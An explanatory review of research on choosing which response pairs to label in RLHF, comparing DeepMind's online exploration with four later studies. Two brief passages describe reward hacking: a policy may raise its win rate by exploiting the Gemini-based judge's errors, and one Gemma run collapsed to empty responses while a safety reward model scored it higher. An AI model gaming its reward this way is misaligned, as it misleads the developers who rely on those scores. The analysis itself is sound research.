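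### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

The Google DeepMind team compared its method with three others that share the same starting policy and similar training rules.

| Method | Responses for labelling come from | Reward model and policy train | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original policy | once, after all labels are in | random |
| Periodic | a policy replaced every 25,600 labels | from scratch at each replacement | random |
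| Online | the current policy | after every 64 labels | random |
| Online with exploration | the current policy | after every 64 labels | largest variance |

Offline training is the standard form of RLHF described at the start. All four methods train the reward model in a single pass over its labels, so repeated passes don't explain the differences between them.

Online training had a problem of its own. In earlier versions, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave a worse policy than the team's solution, which is to add a small positive constant, ε, to the training signal. When the policy trains on response A paired with response B, the signal for A is

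P(A beats B) − ½ + ε,

where the reward model supplies the probability. A positive signal makes A more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that the reward model gives A an 80% chance. Without the constant, A gets +0.3 and B gets −0.3. With an ε of 0.05, they get +0.35 and −0.25.

The paper shows that this prevents the collapse but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that making a response less likely frees probability that can go to any other text, including nonsense, while making one more likely concentrates probability on text the policy already writes. The constant strengthens the second effect relative to the first. The usual safeguard is also weaker here, because the penalty for moving away keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions instead of the original policy.

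The team also tried training the policy online directly from the labels, with no reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than online training with a reward model. A reward model can score responses that nobody has labelled, and in each round the policy learns from 64 prompts with labels and 64 without.

### A tenfold saving

The team measured each policy's win rate against the original one on 1,000 new prompts. Online training with exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. To make the comparison fairer, the team tuned each of the other methods separately and let offline training keep its best checkpoint. It also tried replacing the other methods' simple scoring layer with a larger one like its own method's, but this did not improve their results.

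In the win-rate curves, plain online training and periodic training both score above offline training, and online training with exploration scores well above both. Fresh responses and selection therefore each contributed to the improvement. The researchers describe both gains as "enormous" but quantify only the total. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that the two simpler methods help but fall short of online training with exploration.

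Comparing the two online methods is the better test of selection, since little else differs between them. But the policy also trains on the pairs sent to the judge, so choosing more varied pairs changes the policy's training directly as well as through the reward model.

Online training's advantage over offline training may not come from fresh responses alone. Offline training updates the policy on two random responses per prompt, while online training generates 16 and mainly uses those with the highest and lowest scores, which gives a stronger signal. A developer could in principle select responses this way with a fixed set of labels too.

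Periodic training can't show any benefit at 20,000 labels because it collects the same kind of data as offline training until it switches to its first new policy, after 25,600 labels. A shorter period might bring it closer to online training, but the team notes that retraining both models from scratch more often soon takes too much compute.

### The projection to a million labels

The paper also projects that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels offline, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each. The researchers fitted the following curve to the results of each method:

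win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a. After that, each doubling of the labels cuts the share of lost comparisons by the same percentage, and a larger b means a larger cut.

If the two methods have different values of b, the gain keeps growing with the number of labels. To match n labels with exploration, offline training needs a number of labels proportional to

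n^(b with exploration / b offline).

This exponent must be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million. Doubling the number of labels collected with exploration would then have the same effect as collecting about 4.5 times as many offline labels.

The result is very sensitive to the offline curve, which the projection extends to 5,000 times the largest dataset tested. If the offline b were 10% higher and the curve still passed through the same win rate at 200,000 labels, offline training would need about 460 million labels instead of a billion. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it match exploration, and the gain would have no finite value. If exploration levelled off, the gain could stop growing. In the 2024 experiments, all the curves appeared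 to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their small reward models.

The tenfold gain was measured and is much stronger evidence than the thousandfold gain. It is also compatible with the √log M law, because that law applies only to pairs chosen in advance.

### Gemini as both annotator and judge

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the labels in these experiments and also calculated the win rates. As with any gold reward model, a policy can raise its win rate by exploiting the model's errors, so efficient exploration might simply find those errors with fewer labels. Evaluating the final policies with people or an unrelated reward model would help rule this out.

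The team sampled the simulated labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels include random disagreement but not real annotators' habits. Christiano and colleagues used both human and simulated labels. On most of their Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano's team suggested that this was partly because contractors made mistakes or disagreed, and partly because the contractors worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

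An uneven pace could also be a problem for online training of language models, where the policy can't be updated until each batch of 64 labels arrives. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes 313 rounds. If annotators needed an hour per round, the labeling would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but more of the responses would come from an outdated policy.

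Other researchers can't easily check the result, because the prompts come from an internal Google collection that covers writing, coding, maths and other subjects. The paper also states that it isn't meant to give enough detail to reproduce the experiments, and it omits the value of ε, for example. According to *Benjamin Van Roy*, Stanford University's profile of the professor who founded the DeepMind team, Google products use the team's technology to adapt language models to human feedback. That suggests the methods are useful outside a simulation, but the profile gives no measurements. Independent tests of active selection have often found it no better than random choice.

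## When random choice does as well: tests of active selection, 2022–2026

Google DeepMind's tenfold saving came from experiments with a simulated judge. Four other groups tested selected comparisons against random ones between 2022 and 2026, and their results range from a loss to a large gain.

### Ensembles built from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active selection on OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries. They made several copies of a language model with 417 million parameters and gave each copy a new scoring layer with random weights. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each copy on a random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice.

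The team repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from about 93,000 and used a selection rule to choose one, until it had 4,096 for training. One rule was to choose the comparison on which the copies' predictions varied most, another was Thompson sampling, and a third was to choose the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%. None did significantly better than random choice on either Reddit posts or news articles.

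The accuracy test was not very sensitive. Even when trained on all the comparisons, the model was right on only 61.8% of test pairs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. In OpenAI's experiments, doubling the data added about 1.1 points, so Gleave and Irving could have missed a selection rule that halved the number of labels needed, though a tenfold reduction would have been easier to detect.

Their second test is more informative because it checks the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and sampled labels from them to train a new ensemble. This let them calculate the ensemble's error on every pair. The correlation between this error and the disagreement within the ensemble was 0.25 with three copies and at most 0.36 with 42 copies, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in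 error.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained model only slightly, so it needs few labels, but the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues had no shared pretraining, and by Gleave and Irving's count, selection helped on about three-quarters of their robot and game tasks. Gleave and Irving did not test ensembles built from different pretrained models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later confirmed that sharing pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models.

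### Selecting pairs without a separate reward model

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the ordinary reward model loss, but calculates a response's score from the policy itself:

score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy).

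The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the selection rule then works in two stages:

1. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the responses. These are prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many possible answers.
2. From those prompts, it keeps the pairs with the largest difference in score.

Oh and colleagues call the rule uncertainty-based, but its second stage picks the pairs on which the policy's prediction is most confident. Labels that agree with a confident prediction change the policy very little, so the rule helps only if enough of those predictions are wrong. The rule also uses a single model, so it cannot distinguish well-supported predictions from poorly supported ones, which is what an ensemble is meant to do.

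The team trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness prompts and on UltraFeedback's general instructions. Each task had 10,000 examples, and each run lasted 625 steps. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with GPT-5 judges. The table shows how often the GPT-5 judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's, averaged over three runs.

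| Task | Policy | Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

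Oh and colleagues argue that random pairs are good enough because a strong pretrained model needs little steering and its own responses are already informative. This would explain a tie, but not a loss of up to 19 points. With the GPT-5 judges, the selected pairs must have been less useful than average ones, plausibly because the selection rule prefers confident predictions. The team tested only this rule, so its results are weak evidence about rules based on an ensemble.

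Active selection appeared to help where training was unstable. In one Gemma run, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate, as judged by a safety reward model, rose above 70%. To detect such collapses, the team also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma trained on harmlessness with this judge, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but did not fall with selected pairs.

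However, selecting pairs did not reliably protect against large drops in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. The large variation between runs suggests that in most of these cases only one run in three had collapsed, so the difference between six and three could easily be chance.

### Choosing among answers from 30 models

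*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a much more varied set of responses. For each prompt, 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote an answer. A selection rule picked two answers, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored both to decide the winner. An ensemble of 20 small networks learned from these labels and guided the next choices, 64 prompts at a time.

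The team compared nine rules on four sets of prompts. It used each resulting dataset to train an ordinary reward model and, with DPO, a policy, both starting from Tulu 3 8B. It tested the reward model on RewardBench 2 and the policy on four benchmarks. The table shows the gain over the starting model for seven of the rules, in points, averaged over the four prompt sets.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model | Policy |
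|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 28.3 | 4.3 |
| Best against worst, according to the judge | 30 | 32.8 | 12.1 |
| Always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| Predicted best against predicted worst (DRTS) | 2 | 30.6 | 10.6 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 31.9 | 10.9 |

The team devised the last two rules. DRTS draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest gap between one response's highest plausible score and the other's lowest.

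Policies improved more when the two responses in a pair differed widely in quality. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the judge gave the two responses chosen by double Thompson sampling average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, so the policy learned mostly from near-ties. With DRTS, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either of the team's two rules were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs.

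It is less clear that uncertainty estimates contributed to this gain. The fixed rule of always preferring the larger Qwen model used no estimates and no labels, yet gave the best policies. The experiment also did not test a rule that takes the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores, so it cannot separate the value of exploring uncertain responses from the value of finding a large gap.

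The advantage also depends on training with DPO. With SimPO, another method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, random pairs from the UltraFeedback prompts improved the policy by 16.6 points, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 17.5 for DeltaUCB. Results with SimPO typically varied by 1.5 points between runs. But random choice needed a large dataset to do this well, so selection could still reduce the number of labels needed.

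The gains were smaller for reward models. The team reports that training on about 40,000 selected pairs matched training on the full dataset of 60,000 without active selection. DeltaUCB beat random choice by 2.3 to 6.1 points on all four sets of prompts, and the team treats differences below 2 points as noise.

Even this advantage may be overstated. The team tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each active rule and reported the best, whereas random choice has no ensemble settings to tune. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the reported gains were 31.2 for DRTS and 33.9 for DeltaUCB. When the team repeated both rules with five random seeds, the averages were 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as random choice's 27.8. The repeated runs may have used settings tuned for policies, which would have lowered their averages. The policy gains held up much better, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for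 DeltaUCB, against 4.6 for random choice.

The fixed Qwen pairing gave the best policies but the worst reward models. The larger model's response is always labelled as better in this dataset, so a reward model can predict the labels by detecting which model wrote each response, which helps little on RewardBench 2. Best-against-worst avoided this problem by drawing on all 30 models, but it required judging 15 times as many responses as random choice.

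The ensemble also benefited from earlier labels, which the reported savings exclude. Its networks took their input from a 4-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose training data contained 26 million comparisons. The ensemble might choose less well at the start in a specialised field where no good reward model exists yet.

### Pairs whose winner is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, propose a rule that ignores a pair once its winner is clear, however uncertain the exact score margin remains. The rule calculates

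remaining uncertainty = uncertainty in the margin − size of the estimated margin,

and labels the pair with the highest value. A negative value means that the whole plausible range lies on one side of zero, so the winner is settled. Here is an example with three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated margin | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 ± 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
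| C | 0.05 ± 0.2 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.15 |

Zhao and Jun's rule selects B. Selecting the widest range would give A, though its winner is already clear, and selecting the estimate closest to zero would give C, though the model's estimates already show that C is nearly a tie.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and labels for one give no information about the others. In 99 of them the true margin is 1, and in the last it is 0.1. Settling a margin of ε takes roughly 1/ε² labels, so the hard pair needs about 100 and each of the others about one. The widest-range rule spreads labels about equally across all the pairs, so it needs around 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs around 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

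The goal in the proof is to rank every pair correctly, including near-ties, where a mistake does little harm. The proof also assumes that labelling a pair again gives an independent answer, so errors average out. In Anthropic's public data, which Zhao and Jun used for their experiments, each pair has one fixed label. If that label is wrong, selecting the pair adds an error that selecting it again cannot correct.

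These experiments used a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only a linear scoring layer on its representations, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the paper's selection rule gave higher accuracy on unseen comparisons than random choice and four other rules. Rules that ignored the labels did well early but then improved slowly, while the rule that chose comparisons with estimates near zero started slowly and caught up.

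Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices, and the new rule scored higher than all five alternatives under both models at each of three label budgets. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Zhao and Jun's result is the best evidence here that selection can help with human labels and pairs that already exist. The fixed representation probably made selection easier, because standard formulas estimate a linear layer's uncertainty fairly accurately. Gleave and Irving retrained whole networks in their ensemble, and its uncertainty estimates were poor. Zhao and Jun did not test whether the advantage holds when developers train the whole reward model, as they normally do.

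### Conditions under which selection pays

Variety among the responses is the condition that has been tested most directly. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their policy experiment with DRTS on smaller sets of models. Results were much worse with only the 15 largest models than with all 30, but remained competitive with the five largest and five smallest. DRTS selects for a gap in quality, so it needs some weak responses to choose from.

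Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind got its saving from 16 responses by a single policy. Google DeepMind's selection rule resembles InfoMax, which chose the most uncertain outcomes in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment. InfoMax produced reward models about as good as those from random choice, but worse policies. It often picked responses from small, old models, whose quality was unpredictable. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the uncertain responses came from the policy being improved, so learning to rank them was directly useful. This difference may explain the conflicting results, but neither team tested the same rule on both kinds of responses.

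Better uncertainty estimates should also help. Gleave and Irving showed that theirs were poor, but none of these four experiments kept the selection rule fixed and varied only the quality of the estimates. Even accurate estimates are not enough if the rule selects pairs that matter little for the policy.

The options available for selection also matter. Gleave and Irving chose among existing summaries, and they warn that newly written pairs might be more informative. Zhao and Jun nevertheless found that active selection helped with existing pairs. Melikidze and colleagues labelled one pair for every prompt, so they tested only the choice of responses. Oh and colleagues selected both prompts and pairs but did not test the two stages separately, so selecting prompts might have helped while selecting pairs did harm.

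Selected pairs can also have noisier labels. Gleave and Irving think this is why choosing pairs with predictions near 50% failed, since annotators could have decided many of them either way. None of these papers tested this directly by running the same selection rule with both clean and noisy labels. Selection still worked with Google DeepMind's noisy simulated labels, so noise does not always cancel the benefit.

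A rule that focuses on hard pairs can also fail because it neglects features that those pairs don't test. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 pairs were hard and mostly tested the same feature. Choosing the pairs with estimates closest to zero concentrated the labels on the hard pairs and left the model uncertain about many of the easy ones, which depended on other features.

The extra computing time for active selection matters more when a program labels the pairs than when a person does. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds for a round of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify if a program labels the pairs almost instantly. But Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes per comparison, so labelling a batch of 64 would take more than five hours, and the extra three minutes would hardly matter.

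Melikidze and colleagues' figures allow a similar estimate. They used 600 GPU hours to generate 30 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, 600 to judge them and 32 for selection. If computing time is proportional to the number of responses, generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, selecting one pair per prompt and judging only those pairs would take about 112 GPU hours. Generating and judging 60,000 random pairs would take about 80. Selection therefore needs somewhat more computing but 50,000 fewer labels, which would save $25,000 at the 50 cents per human-checked pair that Skywork assumed. This estimate applies to policies trained with DPO and assumes that people's labels would work as well as the Qwen judge's.
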